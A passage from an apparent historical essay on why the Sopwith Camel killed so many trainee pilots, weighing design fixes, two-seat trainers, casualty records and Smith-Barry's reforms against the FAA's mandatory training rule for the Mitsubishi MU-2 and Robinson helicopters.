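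A larger tail would have dealt with the instability more directly. The Camel would have needed a horizontal tail a third larger, and a fin and rudder about 18 per cent larger, to match the Pup's tail and fin volumes at the same distance from the centre of gravity. This would have moved the neutral point back, damped the aircraft's swings, and given the pilot more rudder to counter the engine's precession. The Camel would have been more manageable but still not docile, because the extra weight would have cancelled a little of the benefit and the Pup was itself unstable in pitch.

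Sopwith knew about this remedy. Hale describes how the company enlarged the tail of its next fighter, the Dolphin, in stages during 1917. History of War also mentions an experiment with a larger vertical tail on a Camel but doesn't give the result. A good result would make the failure to adopt the larger tail much harder to defend.

The tank could also have gone somewhere else. The "Comic", a night-fighter version of the Camel, partly returned to the layout of the Pup and the Triplane. The flash of the standard guns blinded pilots in the dark, so the Comic had two Lewis guns above the top wing instead. To reload them, the pilot had to sit about a foot further back, and the tank moved forward to compensate.

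The Comic, an existing version of the Camel, was probably not much safer for a beginner. Moving the tank forward only offset moving the pilot back, so with full tanks the centre of gravity would have stayed about where it was. If the tank moved forward by a foot, burning all the petrol would have shifted the centre of gravity by about 2.3 inches instead of 4.2. The aircraft would therefore have been less nose-heavy on landing, but as tail-heavy as before on take-off. To fix the take-off, Sopwith would have had to rearrange more of the aircraft or combine the new tank position with a bigger tail.

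The Comic shows that the Camel's layout could be changed once somebody had a reason to do it. Hale calls the conversions ungainly and says they did not distinguish themselves, but he is judging them as night fighters.

None of these changes would have removed the rotary engine or its delicate mixture control. The RFC did change engines for other reasons. According to Hale, the Clerget gave it constant trouble, and it eventually switched to the Le Rhône or an improved Clerget. In August 1917 a Camel also flew with a 100-horsepower Gnome, in case the usual engines ran short. It performed about as well as the others, and according to History of War, some Gnome Camels may have gone to training units, though that doesn't mean pupils would have found the Gnome easier to manage.

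### Replacing the Camel

Britain also had fighters that were easier to fly. The S.E.5a was significantly faster than the Camel and less demanding, and many of the most successful British pilots of 1917 and 1918 flew the S.E.5 family, according to History of War. The Dolphin first appeared in May 1917, and twelve pilots of No. 19 Squadron who tried the fourth prototype reported that it was "very stable" and easy to fly. Both aircraft had V8 engines with stationary cylinders, so they lacked the Camel's large spinning mass in the nose.

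The S.E.5a and the Dolphin both used the Hispano-Suiza engine, as did the French SPAD XIII, and there were too few engines for all three. Some of the firms that made the engine under licence had trouble with the gearing, and one produced gears that were too soft. Finished S.E.5a and Dolphin airframes sat in Britain without engines. In March 1918 the Ministry of Munitions recorded that the shortage affected the Dolphin just as it did the S.E.5. Ordering more of either aircraft to replace the Camel would have produced more airframes without engines.

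The Dolphin also did badly with the pupils it was supposed to suit. Leslie Hollinghurst, later an air chief marshal, thought it one of the best war machines ever built. But he said that it got an undeserved reputation in the training units for stalling quickly, and that trainees never fully trusted it. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about reputations among trainees, including the Camel's.

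The Snipe, Sopwith's successor to the Camel, was a better answer. It also had a rotary engine but was faster and more stable, so a rotary fighter did not have to be as unsteady as the Camel. The Snipe was "already amassing flying hours" by January 1918, according to H. King's history of Sopwith aircraft, reproduced on flyingmachines.ru, but History of War dates its first combat to October. So for most of 1918, schools that had to prepare pilots for Camel squadrons had to teach them on the Camel.

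### Why nobody changed it

The histories record the accidents and the two-seaters, but not a decision to reject a safer Camel. Nobody with the authority to order one may ever have considered it. The reasons usually given for not redesigning the Camel are well-documented facts about the war, but the connection between those facts and the lack of a redesign is an inference.

Pilots prized agility in an aircraft as slow as the Camel, so a commander could reasonably have refused any change that made it turn less quickly. But an adjustable tailplane would have reduced its agility very little. A larger tail would have reduced it somewhat, depending on the tail's size. The RAF made the steadier Snipe its standard fighter after the war, so it was willing to accept more stability when it came with more speed.

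Wartime output is a stronger reason. The War Office placed its first Camel contract on 22 May 1917, before any pupil could have crashed one. By the end of that year it had ordered 3,450, and 1,325 had been delivered. Nine companies built the Camel, and Sopwith made only 500 of the 5,495 that History of War counts. A change to the design therefore meant new drawings and parts at factories under pressure to deliver. Ease of production had already influenced the Camel's shape, according to Hale, who says Sopwith made the upper wing flat to simplify its manufacture and doubled the upward angle of the lower wing to compensate. The company may have given the Camel a fixed tailplane for the same reason, but that is a guess.

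Even so, the factories did change the Camel during its production run, giving it new engines, a better mechanism for firing through the propeller, and guns that fed from opposite sides. These changes helped it fight or kept it flying. A larger fin would not obviously have been harder to introduce than a different engine, and a station workshop that could build a second cockpit could probably have fitted a larger fin.

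The shortage of Hispano-Suiza engines was a good reason not to replace the Camel with the S.E.5a or the Dolphin, but it had no bearing on whether to give the Camel a bigger tail, which didn't require a different engine.

Some experienced pilots also thought that the aircraft did not need changing. Macmillan, who trusted the Avro to prepare a pupil for the Camel, wrote that the people who found the Camel particularly difficult were usually those who knew little about it. If that was right, the remedy was better teaching on the Avro, and even the two-seat Camel was unnecessary. But Strange's pupils kept spinning in at the Central Flying School, where the teaching ought to have been good. Neither man was a neutral witness, since Macmillan was trying to calm nervous pupils and Strange was describing a problem that he had gone on to solve. Strange's evidence deserves more weight on this point,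 because he had seen what happened when careful instructors sent pupils up alone, and he thought it bad enough to start taking fuel tanks out of fighters. There is no evidence that Macmillan's opinion influenced anyone who could have ordered a redesign.

The best defence of leaving the Camel alone is timing. The danger to pupils became clear only after mass production had begun. By the time the two-seaters appeared, the Camel's replacement, the Snipe, was flying or about to fly, and anyone at Sopwith who spent the winter redesigning the Camel would not have been working on the Snipe. Moving the tank would have meant rearranging the whole front of the aircraft. The redesigned Camel might have reached the schools only a few months before the Snipe was due, whereas the workshops could fit dual control straight away.

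That defence is weaker for the smaller changes. By History of War's figures, the factories built about 4,170 Camels, three-quarters of the total, after the end of 1917. A larger tail or an adjustable tailplane introduced early in 1918 could have been on most of the Camels built, including many of those that pupils flew that summer. Either change would also have protected pupils when they flew alone, which dual control could not do.

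## What the casualty records show

If the two-seat Camels made training safer, fewer pupils should have died in Camels after the schools got them, around the beginning of 1918. The figures that museums and magazines usually give can't show whether that happened, because they give a single total for the whole war and don't separate pupils from other pilots.

### The usual figures

The Great War Flying Museum's page on the *Sopwith Camel* gives the standard figures of 413 pilots killed in combat in Camels and 385 dead from other causes, but cites no source. The 385 figure was already circulating by October 2003, when *sopwith camel kill/loss ratio* (old hoodoo, 2003), a newsgroup post, repeated it but put combat deaths at about 1,400.

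The most likely source of the usual two figures for Camel deaths is a roll of the dead, Chris Hobson's *Airmen Died in the Great War* (1995). In the forum thread *Lt Reginald Hawkins RAF* (jimmyjames, 2004), a contributor called Dolphin wrote that 831 pilots had died flying Camels, 424 of them in action, which leaves 407 who died in other ways. Dolphin put all British and Empire air deaths at 9,352, the same total as Hobson's. The usual two figures add up to 798, so somebody may have sorted the same names slightly differently, but this is a guess.

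Walter Boyne's 2012 profile in Air Force Magazine gave nearly 1,800 combat deaths and 365 deaths in accidents. His accident figure is close to the others, but his combat figure can't be right. Spruce counts 3,765 men of the RFC, the Australian Flying Corps and the RAF killed in action in the entire war, and Camel pilots could not have been nearly half of them. *Entente aircraft losses* (Olham, 2010) reports a database search that found 656 Camels lost on the Western Front with the pilot dead or a prisoner. Camels also fought on other fronts, and Spruce leaves out the navy's own air service, but those gaps are much too small to explain the difference.

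Between 365 and 407 pilots probably died in Camels for reasons other than combat. Besides pupils, they included ferry pilots delivering new aircraft, test pilots, and experienced men who crashed on practice flights behind the lines in France. The National Museum of the United States Air Force counts them all as training deaths, saying that more than 380 men "died training to fly the aircraft".

Even the service's own returns mixed training deaths with deaths on other duties. A return for November 1918, described in a forum discussion begun by MikeMeech (2016), lists 73 deaths under the heading of training accidents at home. Eight of the dead were testing aircraft, eight were ferrying them and seven were on other duties, which leaves 50 training deaths.

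### How many pupils died

A much larger figure has long circulated in print. In *The First of the Few* (1982), Denis Winter wrote that official figures listed 14,166 dead pilots, 8,000 of whom had died while training in Britain. There were no such official figures. As MikeMeech points out, the official history counted 6,166 dead and 3,212 missing or interned across all ranks and trades. Winter's figure for pilots alone is higher than those two counts combined.

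Forum researcher MikeMeech searched the electronic edition of Hobson's roll and found at most 1,674 training-related deaths worldwide. Another forum researcher, Perth Digger, counted only the RFC's training accidents at home in 1917 and found 338 deaths in 299 crashes.

Spruce made the fullest recount, using the service's accident casualty cards and sorting the deaths by unit. Of 1,805 accidental flying deaths in Britain, 1,362 certainly or probably happened in training. Those training deaths were 15 per cent of the 8,820 war dead in his study. Including deaths at the schools in Egypt, Canada and the United States raises the share to about 18 per cent. Spruce rounds this up to 20, although he writes 25 elsewhere in the same chapter.

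His 8,820 includes mechanics who never flew and men who died of influenza, so a fairer comparison is with the 6,615 men he lists as killed in action or killed while flying. Training accounts for about 24 per cent of those deaths. That is still a terrible toll, but it is far fewer deaths than Winter's "8,000" and a far smaller share than the two-thirds that one popular history claimed in 2012.

Spruce's totals by year are:

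| Year | Killed in action | Killed while flying, not in action |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 6 | 7 |
| 1915 | 54 | 32 |
| 1916 | 336 | 174 |
| 1917 | 1,380 | 768 |
| 1918 | 1,989 | 1,869 |

The RAF Museum says that for most of the war, training units suffered more casualties than combat caused. If it means deaths, that doesn't fit these figures, which show that combat killed more men than all flying accidents, in training or out of it, in every year after 1914.

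The table also makes the Camel's most quoted statistic look less remarkable. For every 100 Camel pilots who died in combat, about 93 died in other ways. For British aircraft of all kinds in 1918, the number was 94, but that figure includes trainers such as the Avro, in which almost all deaths were accidental. The typical front-line aircraft must therefore have had a lower ratio of non-combat to combat deaths than the Camel.

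Australian figures show a similar pattern. Dolphin, who had also researched the Australian Flying Corps, said in MikeMeech's discussion that 50 of its pilots and pupils died in training accidents. Sixteen died in Camels, ten in Avros, ten in R.E.8s and two in S.E.5as. Australia had one front-line squadron flying Camels and one flying S.E.5as for most of 1918, so it needed to train pilots for both. The difference between sixteen deaths and two is large, although the numbers are small and nobody has worked out how many hours the pupils flew on each type.

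In MikeMeech's search, about 55 per cent of accidental flying deaths happened in training. If the same share applies to the 385, roughly 210 of them were pupils. The true number could be higher, because the Camel was hard on beginners, or lower, because pupils flew it only near the end of their course.

### What the accident cards record

There seems to be no count behind the claim, sometimes made, that one in three Camel crashes happened on a pilot's first solo flight in a Camel. The claim would be hard to check from lists of the dead, because most crashes killed nobody. fetubi, who wrote a book on air casualties, found that airmen walked away from four out of five accidents on the Western Front.

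A researcher could at least test the claim for deaths. According to the roll on the website Air of Authority, Second Lieutenant Vincent Lashford died when his R.E.8 dived into the ground on his first solo flight in that type of aircraft, so the information sometimes survives. But a card with no mention of a first solo doesn't rule one out, because the officer who filled it in may have omitted it.

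MikeMeech's discussion includes the card entries for November 1918. In the first thirteen days of the month, sixteen men died or suffered injuries in Camels. The entries don't describe any of these as first solos, although they do for one man who crashed an Avro. Seven of the sixteen died, all of them at training units:

- Two lost control in the way that gave the Camel its name among pupils. One let his speed fall as he turned in to land, and spun. The other got into a flat spin upside down.
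- Two were practising attacks on ground targets. One couldn't pull out of his dive, and the other's wings folded back as he tried to.
- One collided with another aircraft.
- Two dived into the ground for reasons that the cards don't make clear.

This is a tiny sample, covering only two weeks at the very end of the war. But it shows that pupils who had got past their first flight could still die in Camels in ways that a few lessons in a two-seater would not have prevented.

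One of the unexplained dives killed Flight Cadet Vernon Gibson on 9 November, in a Camel with the serial number F1946, the same number as the two-seater photographed at Leighterton ten weeks later. Gibson's card suggests that he fainted, and the list gives no passenger. If the serial is right, a workshop repaired the aircraft after his death. It may have fitted the second cockpit then, or Gibson may already have been flying a two-seater alone. The serial on his card may also be wrong, as it is on several other cards in the list.

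Flight Cadet Harry Matthews, who spun while turning in to land, died on 12 November at the Central Flying School. Strange and Morgan had built their two-seaters there at least eight months earlier.

The cards are less reliable on why people crashed. Spruce noticed that the recorded cause tended to be the pilot if he died and was nearly always the machine if he lived. Spruce tried to judge each case afresh and still attributed 1,174 of the 1,805 deaths to the pilot, which is 80 per cent of those with a known cause. Stalling was the most common cause in every year of the war, and many of the stalls followed an engine failure just after take-off.

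But a death can be "pilot error" in Spruce's sense even if the aircraft needed changing. Instructors told every pupil to land straight ahead, so Spruce counts it as an error when a pilot choked his engine with too rich a mixture and then turned back towards the aerodrome. A Camel pupil who died this way did make a mistake, but he was also flying an aircraft that needed a delicate adjustment at a dangerous moment. Experience did not always help. Spruce's best-known example of a pilot who turned back and died is Major James McCudden, one of the most decorated British pilots of the war.

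In May 1917 the RFC set up an Accidents Committee under Mervyn O'Gorman of the Royal Aircraft Factory, with orders to look for faults in the design and structure of aircraft instead of blaming individuals. The committee wrote more than 60 reports in the last three months of that year. When a control lever broke on one aircraft, the designers changed the part. After a cadet died in a Curtiss JN-4, a two-seat trainer, the Training Division imposed a capability limit by banning stunts in the type instead of strengthening the airframe.

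Reports on the Camel led the service to officially name the engine's gyroscopic effect as a significant cause of beginners' accidents. The service therefore had an official process for requesting a fix and knew about the Camel's problem. Spruce mentions no later change to the Camel's design. O'Gorman wrote that accident data made it possible to judge "the necessary compromise between safety and military efficiency". Perhaps someone made that judgement about the Camel, but no record of the decision has been found.

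### Deaths per flying hour

The best evidence on the two-seaters would compare deaths per hour flown in Camels, or per pupil, before and after the two-seaters arrived. No such figures seem to exist. Spruce couldn't even find consistent flying hours for British training as a whole.

Accidental flying deaths in Britain, in and out of training, rose from 425 in 1917 to 1,110 in 1918, as the two-seat Camels were being introduced. But the service was also teaching far more people, and many more of them were flying Camels, so these totals can't show whether the two-seaters made training safer.

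A few overall rates survive, and historians have misread them. S. F. Wise, the Canadian official historian, gave 1.34 deaths per 1,000 hours of training between January and October 1918, or one death every 746 hours. Lee Kennett, an American historian, took this to mean one death every 1,340 hours. Morley and others compared Kennett's figure with another of one death every 790 hours and concluded that training had become about 40 per cent safer after Smith-Barry's reforms. Spruce shows that the 790 and 746 figures are two estimates for the same ten months, so the apparent improvement came from Kennett's error.

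Spruce also cites a return from the end of October 1918 that gives an average of 100 training deaths a month. Pupils and instructors flew 76,928 hours that October, so the rate was about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 hours. Spruce gives 1.5, which looks like a slip. He concludes that any improvement was marginal at best.

These rates all come from 1918, when Smith-Barry's methods were already spreading and at least some schools probably had two-seat Camels. They suggest that training was about as deadly in October as over the year as a whole. Without a reliable rate for early 1917, nobody can say whether training was more or less deadly in 1918.

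Whether the schools were doing better also depends partly on whether deaths are counted per flying hour or per pupil, because a longer course exposed each pupil to the risk for more hours. At 1.34 deaths per 1,000 hours, a pupil who flew 15 hours had about a 2 per cent chance of dying, and one who flew 50 hours had nearly 7 per cent. The extra practice may well have made each hour safer, but unless it cut the hourly risk by more than two-thirds, the longer course would still have killed a larger share of its pupils. Those who survived it were presumably less likely to be shot down.

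If a Camel school's accident rate had fallen by half when its two-seater arrived, that alone would not have proved that the two-seater was responsible. According to Wise, accidents at Canadian schools fell from one every 1,560 hours in July 1918 to one every 5,800 in October. These schools had no Avros or two-seat Camels and flew the underpowered Curtiss JN-4. Wise credited Smith-Barry's methods, but Spruce doubts this because he found no sign that anyone had officially sent them to Canada and doubts that it had enough instructors to teach them. Whoever is right, a school's accident rate could apparently improve more than threefold in three months without a better aircraft.

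### Smith-Barry and the Avro

Smith-Barry's training system is the strongest alternative explanation for any improvement, because it spread at almost the same time as the two-seat Camel. The RFC sent out 500 copies of his methods in October 1917 and ordered all new instructors to learn them at Gosport. The two-seater appeared that winter.

Smith-Barry wrote that his object was to show pupils how to get out of danger rather than to keep them out of it, and then "make them go and repeat the process alone". An instructor would put an Avro into a spin and bring it out, have the pupil do the same under supervision, and then send him up alone. At least half of the dual instruction came after the first solo, so that the instructor could correct bad habits the pupil had picked up by himself. A pupil taught this way knew what a spin felt like before he sat in a Camel, though he would not have known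 how quickly a Camel got into one.

Smith-Barry claimed that his methods also saved aircraft, but his evidence was weak. In November 1917 he reported on the number of machines that needed major repairs each day:

- At the French school at Pau, 5 out of 40, or 12.5 per cent.
- In the RFC's Training Brigade, 109 out of 1,113, or nearly 10 per cent.
- At Gosport, 0.48 out of 15 or 16, or about 3 per cent.

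In *The Man and the Myth*, Spruce (2024) objects that the Gosport rate was based on "just twelve" aircraft, but his thesis gives the number as 15 or 16. The larger number fits Smith-Barry's percentage better, since 0.48 out of 12 would be 4 per cent.

Either way, the figures have bigger problems than the size of the fleet. Over the 60 days or so that the evidence covers, 0.48 a day comes to about 29 major repairs. At the Training Brigade's rate, a fleet of that size would have needed about 90. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but the choice of pupils might. In one group of thirteen whose results Smith-Barry sent to his superiors, twelve had already flown as observers. His figures also covered only elementary instruction, as a reader at the time noted in the margin, while the brigade's covered every stage. Above all, he was counting broken aircraft rather than deaths, and pilots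 often survived the crashes.

Later admirers were less accurate. In 1930 one wrote that the RFC lost one life for every ten hours of instruction before Gosport and one for every 141 hours afterwards. Even at the second rate, about 545 people would have died in the hours flown in October 1918, more than five times the actual monthly average.

Spruce also distrusts the documents behind Smith-Barry's reputation. He argues that Smith-Barry reworked some of his wartime papers in 1939, when he was seeking an RAF job, and that a 1976 biography relied on them. Old friends from Smith-Barry's squadron had helped assemble material for the biography and avoided people who might be critical. Norman Macmillan, who wrote the reassuring notes on the Camel, had been a pupil at Gosport. In 1929 he wrote only that he believed Smith-Barry had originated the school. Forty years later, after the friends had approached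 him about writing the book, he called Smith-Barry a genius.

Still, some of the praise came from senior men with less reason to exaggerate. Guy Livingston, who helped run the Training Division, thought the system produced immeasurably better pilots, even though he considered Smith-Barry unfit for high command. Sir Sefton Brancker, one of the heads of military aviation, wrote before his death in 1930 that the system "made training far safer and more thorough". Both men knew the training system well, so their opinion is good evidence that the teaching improved. It is weaker evidence about deaths, since neither gave a death rate.

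Better teaching could even have caused more accidents for a while. In August 1917 the Accidents Committee reported on fourteen similar accidents. It warned that training now regularly included manoeuvres that instructors would have disapproved of a few months earlier, and that these were straining the aircraft. Spruce thinks the reforms were meant to produce pilots who would last longer in France, and that safety at the schools was at most a welcome side effect.

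Some of the credit belongs to the Avro itself. Spruce shows that the RFC had chosen it as a trainer before Smith-Barry took over at Gosport at the end of 1916. Livingston recalled that Major John Salmond, who ran training, had the idea of fitting it with surplus 100-horsepower engines, and that the Training Division converted 200 Avros itself. Each one gave pupils more practice behind a rotary engine with an instructor on board. But the Avros, like the two-seat Camels, reached schools at different times, and nobody has compiled the dates for either.

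### Did the two-seat Camel save lives?

The dual-control Camel probably saved some lives, because an instructor with his own stick could stop a pupil's first mistakes from becoming fatal. This is a strong inference from how the accidents happened, but no count of deaths confirms it.

The two-seaters' effect on the total number of deaths is much less certain. There may have been only a few dozen of them, and pupils such as Fry and Watts were still dying on early Camel flights in the late summer of 1918. Lessons in a two-seater could not have prevented some of the other deaths, such as those in collisions and diving practice. If around 210 people died training on Camels, the two-seaters might have prevented a handful more deaths or several dozen, and we cannot tell which from the surviving figures.

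Dual instruction almost certainly did not make the Camel safe to learn on. Matthews's death shows that a cadet could still spin a Camel into the ground at the school that had invented this remedy. His card does not record whether he had received dual instruction in a Camel. If he had, it was not enough to prevent his death when he flew alone.

The casualty cards give the date, unit and aircraft for each accident, so a researcher could still get a better answer by picking out the Camels and comparing schools that had a two-seater with schools that did not. The researcher would also need a list of which schools had a two-seater and when, and that list is missing.

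## Mandatory training in place of redesign on the Mitsubishi MU-2

Nobody can work out the Camel's death rate before and after the two-seaters arrived. The Mitsubishi MU-2, a Japanese twin-turboprop business aircraft, is much better documented. It had a bad reputation with pilots who had learned on other types, and in 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made training on the aircraft mandatory for everyone who flew it. The FAA did not order any change to the wing, which caused much of the aircraft's unusual behaviour.

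### A small wing and no ailerons

Mitsubishi designed the MU-2 in the 1950s to fly fast and still use short runways. An instructor told the trade publication AIN (2010) that the targets were a 300-knot cruising speed and a 3,000-foot runway. A small wing has less drag at high speed, but it must move faster to carry the same weight, because lift depends on the wing's area multiplied by the square of its speed. Mitsubishi compensated with flaps along the full width of the wing, which slide backwards and down for take-off and landing. Five degrees of flap adds as much as 28 per cent to the wing's area, and the extra area alone lets the aircraft carry its weight at a speed about 12 per cent lower.

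The MU-2's flaps left too little room for effective ailerons. To bank, the pilot instead raises a spoiler, a panel on top of one wing that reduces its lift. Ailerons become less effective as an aircraft slows, so a pilot used to the Beechcraft King Air, a common turboprop, expects slow rolls at low speed. The MU-2 rolls almost as quickly at low speed as at high speed, so the pilot can bank too steeply before noticing. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the wing has to produce twice its normal lift, which raises the stalling speed by 41 per cent. AIN mentions one fatal accident in which the pilot stalled in a manoeuvre like this close to the ground.

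Habits from other aircraft were also dangerous after an engine failure. An MU-2 pilot should raise the landing gear but leave the flaps down, because they provide so much of the lift. "Don't fly it like your Seneca or Baron," the instructor told AIN, referring to two light twin-engine planes. The large propeller blades on the dead engine also create dangerous drag, acting like a flat plate in the airflow. The negative torque system automatically turns them partly edge-on, which cuts the drag by about 70 per cent. If that system fails too, the pilot is unlikely to recover without turning the blades fully edge-on at once.

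American law did not require pilots to learn any of this. It required a type rating, a licence endorsement for one particular model, only for jets and for aircraft weighing more than 12,500 lb. The heaviest MU-2 weighed 11,575 lb at take-off, so anyone with a licence for multi-engined aircraft could fly one without any training in it.

As the MU-2 aged and became cheaper, companies with professional flight departments sold theirs to private owners and air taxi firms. Many of these firms used the aircraft to carry freight, often at night. The FAA's *MU-2B Series Airplane Safety Evaluation Report* (2005) concluded that the new pilots generally had less experience with high-performance aircraft than the previous ones.

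### The FAA's evaluation

The FAA began its evaluation in July 2005, after a rise in accidents. One air taxi firm in Colorado lost two MU-2s in fatal crashes, the first in December 2004 and the second in August 2005, shortly after the evaluation had started. The crashes were quite different. One pilot descended too low and hit high ground. The other reported losing power during the climb and crashed while trying to return to the airport, though investigators later found nothing wrong with the engine. Members of Congress asked the FAA to ground the aircraft, and one of them, Tom Tancredo of Colorado, introduced a bill to do so, according to Flying's *Dangerous Airplanes or Dangerous Pilots?*

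The FAA looked at the aircraft's design, maintenance, operation and pilot training, and searched past accidents for common causes. It also compared the MU-2 with similar turboprops from the same era, counting accidents per aircraft because it had no flying hours for any of them. The FAA's *MU-2B Series Airplane Safety Evaluation Report Appendices Document* (2005) lists 81 fatal accidents among the 675 MU-2s ever on the US register, or 12 per cent. The other types had 194 among 4,055 aircraft, or 4.8 per cent, so the MU-2's figure was 2.5 times as high.

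In its evaluation, the FAA put the MU-2's rate of fatal loss of control during an emergency at seven times that of the other types, but this comparison rests on only eight MU-2 accidents and six in the others. The FAA also warned that MU-2s might simply fly more hours, and more of them at night. In air taxi work, three other turboprops had more fatal accidents per registered aircraft than the MU-2.

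The FAA concluded, as it had after reviews in 1983–84 and 1996–97, that the MU-2 met the rules under which it had originally approved the design. Those rules dated from 1956, so this was a modest endorsement. But the FAA also attributed some accidents to the aircraft's complexity, its differences from comparable twins, and its intolerance of mistakes, which pilots often could not detect or undo.

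The FAA still chose training, for several reasons. Its own pilots flew the MU-2 for 60 hours over 11 days and decided that an average pilot with reasonable training could operate it safely, according to AIN (2006). The FAA also reviewed 23 approved training programmes and found that many taught procedures that contradicted the flight manual. Mitsubishi and most of the owners who commented wanted compulsory training, and a special rule was the quickest way to get it, as FlightGlobal reported. The rule could also require pilots to return for further training, which a type rating did not.

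None of the FAA's proposed actions would have changed the wing. Ordinary ailerons would have required shorter flaps, and the aircraft would then have needed a larger wing to keep the same landing speed. Mitsubishi had stopped making the aircraft about twenty years earlier, and a typical one was worth perhaps $400,000. A new wing would probably have cost so much that requiring one would have effectively grounded the fleet. The FAA estimated that its training rule would cost $25.9 million over ten years, or about $65,000 for each of the 397 aircraft then on the register.

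The FAA did order fixes to other parts of the MU-2. By the end of 2005 it had issued 29 airworthiness directives for the airframe alone. These are binding orders to inspect or modify an aircraft or change how pilots use it. Some of the 29 dealt with flying in ice, a factor in up to 17 fatal accidents. The FAA attributed no accidents to icing after the changes that followed its second review.

### What the rule required

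The FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 108* (2008), or SFAR 108, took effect in April 2008 and gave pilots until February 2009 to comply. It set out three courses:

| Course | Who takes it | Ground training | Flight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Pilots new to the MU-2 | 20 hours | 12 hours, at least 6 in the aircraft |
| Requalification | Pilots with 50 hours in command of an MU-2 in the past two years, or 500 in all | 12 hours | 8 hours |
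| Recurrent | Every pilot, every year | 8 hours | 4 to 6 hours |

Pilots also had to show at the end of training that they could fly the aircraft to a set standard, however many hours they had done. To command an MU-2, they needed at least 100 hours as pilot in command of multi-engine aircraft. Instructors generally needed 300 hours in the MU-2, up from five. The FAA did not exempt experienced pilots, but it gave credit to those who had already taken Mitsubishi's new course.

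The training centred on 28 standard manoeuvres, including stalls, steep turns and engine failures on take-off. Pilots could practise the most dangerous failures on the ground in a training device, which no Camel pupil could do. AIN's writer used the device to practise an engine failure just after take-off in which the negative torque system did not work. The simulated aircraft tended to roll upside down, and the aim was to keep flying it all the way to the ground instead of giving up.

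SFAR 108 also contained a capability limit. Without a working autopilot, a pilot flying at night or on instruments had to bring a second pilot who had taken the training, apart from some short-term exceptions while awaiting repairs. The FAA had filmed and questioned pilots in the cockpit and found that an autopilot greatly reduced their workload. Every pilot also had to use an approved checklist. The evaluation had recommended compulsory training for mechanics as well, but the rule covered only pilots and their instructors.

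### Accidents before and after

The best comparison comes from AIN (2016), which counted accidents to US-registered MU-2s in the eight years before and the eight years after April 2008. The rates below use the 397 aircraft registered in 2005 for the first period. For the second, they use a range of fleet sizes, because the Federal Register (2016), the US government's official journal, put the fleet at about 300, while Aviation Safety's *Saving The MU-2* put it at under 250.

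| | Eight years before | Eight years after |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 16 | 3 |
| Deaths | 35 | 12 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft per year | 5.0 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Deaths per 1,000 aircraft per year | 11.0 | 5.0 to 6.0 |

Fatal accidents per aircraft therefore fell by about 70 to 75 per cent, and deaths by about half. The figure for deaths is less reliable because it depends heavily on how many people were on board. A single crash in Quebec in March 2016 accounted for seven of the twelve deaths. The counts of non-fatal accidents are too inconsistent to use, since AIN found only four in the first period and the FAA's table lists seven for 2001 to 2005 alone.

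The Federal Register instead reports 80 accidents "with 40 fatalities" in the 20 years before the rule. That phrase almost certainly refers to 40 fatal accidents, because the FAA's table lists 94 deaths between 1988 and 2005.

Supporters of the training also point to the MU-2's record in Europe. Flying's *The Human Factor* (2011) says that European countries required a type rating for the MU-2, that the aircraft had an excellent safety record there, and that the rating was the only difference. It is hard to believe that this was the only difference, because the American fleet did so much night freight work. But if the European record was as good as Flying says, it is evidence against the idea that the aircraft was dangerous no matter who flew it.

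### Other explanations for the fall

Luck is one possible explanation for the drop in fatal accidents. If the risk per aircraft had stayed the same and the later fleet had averaged 300 aircraft, there would have been about a 1 in 80 chance of three or fewer of the 19 fatal accidents falling in the second period. With an average fleet of 250, the chance would have been about 1 in 30.

Regulators also tend to act after an unusually bad spell, when accidents often fall anyway. Accidents had fallen after both earlier reviews and then crept up again. But the eight years before SFAR 108 were not unusually bad, averaging two fatal accidents a year, the same as the whole period from 1983 to 2005. The objection that accidents would have fallen anyway is much stronger against comparisons that start from the worst years, such as AIN's earlier count of ten fatal accidents in the 30 months before the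 evaluation.

The fleet may have flown less in the later period, for which no hours have been published. Mitsubishi's American company put average use at more than 30 hours a month for each aircraft, which would make the earlier rate about 1.4 fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours. If 300 aircraft had kept flying that much, the later rate would have been about 0.35. Average use would have had to drop to between seven and nine hours a month to explain the whole improvement. Some drop is likely in such an old fleet, but that would be a very large one.

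Fatal accidents could also have fallen largely because air taxi firms gave up the MU-2. These firms had about 65 of the aircraft in 2005 and 40 per cent of the accidents since 1996. Suppose that all of them had left, that they had accounted for 40 per cent of the fatal accidents too, and that 250 aircraft remained. At the old rate, the other owners would still have had about seven fatal accidents in eight years, more than twice the actual number. When seven are expected, chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in 14, so it is hard to rule out completely that the firms' departure and chance together explain the fall.

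The rule may have driven some pilots away from the MU-2. Those who had not been training faced costs of about $13,000 for requalification and $10,000 a year afterwards. If the least careful of them sold their aircraft, the rule made flying safer by excluding them, without making anyone more skilful.

The timing also makes it harder to credit the rule with the improvement. AIN (2008) reported that no MU-2 had crashed since 2006, so the crash-free period began before the rule existed. Training companies had started teaching the new course early, but only about 6 per cent of pilots had taken it when comments closed on the FAA's first proposal. One year without a fatal accident is weak evidence of improvement, though, because at an average of two fatal accidents a year, about one year in seven would have none by chance. There had also been no fatal accidents in 1994, 1995 or 1999.

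Training was probably the main reason for the improvement. The fall was large and lasted for years, and the course dealt directly with the low-speed handling and engine failures that had been killing people. Training's share of the 70 to 75 per cent fall is much less certain. The FAA had also issued seven new airworthiness directives in 2006, so even here training was not the only change.

Fatal crashes have continued. In April 2025 an MU-2 crashed near Copake, New York, killing the pilot and five passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents independently of the FAA, reported that the pilot had abandoned one landing approach and was being guided towards another when the aircraft fell steeply out of low cloud. Its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025) gives no cause.

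### The Robinson helicopters

The FAA had required training for a particular model only once before, according to AIN (2008). It did so in 1995 with SFAR 73, which covered the Robinson R22, a two-seat helicopter that many schools used for beginners, and the larger R44. SFAR 108 took some of its experience requirements from SFAR 73.

The R22 has a light rotor that stores little energy, so it slows quickly if the pilot demands more lift than the engine can support. At 90 per cent of its normal speed, the rotor produces only 81 per cent of the lift at the same blade angle. A pilot who responds by increasing the angle adds drag and slows the rotor further, until the blades stall and the helicopter falls. SFAR 73 required pilots to learn about this. Around the same time, Robinson helicopters also got an engine governor, which works the throttle automatically to hold the rotor speed steady. The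 governor fixed part of the hazard for every pilot, whether or not they had been trained.

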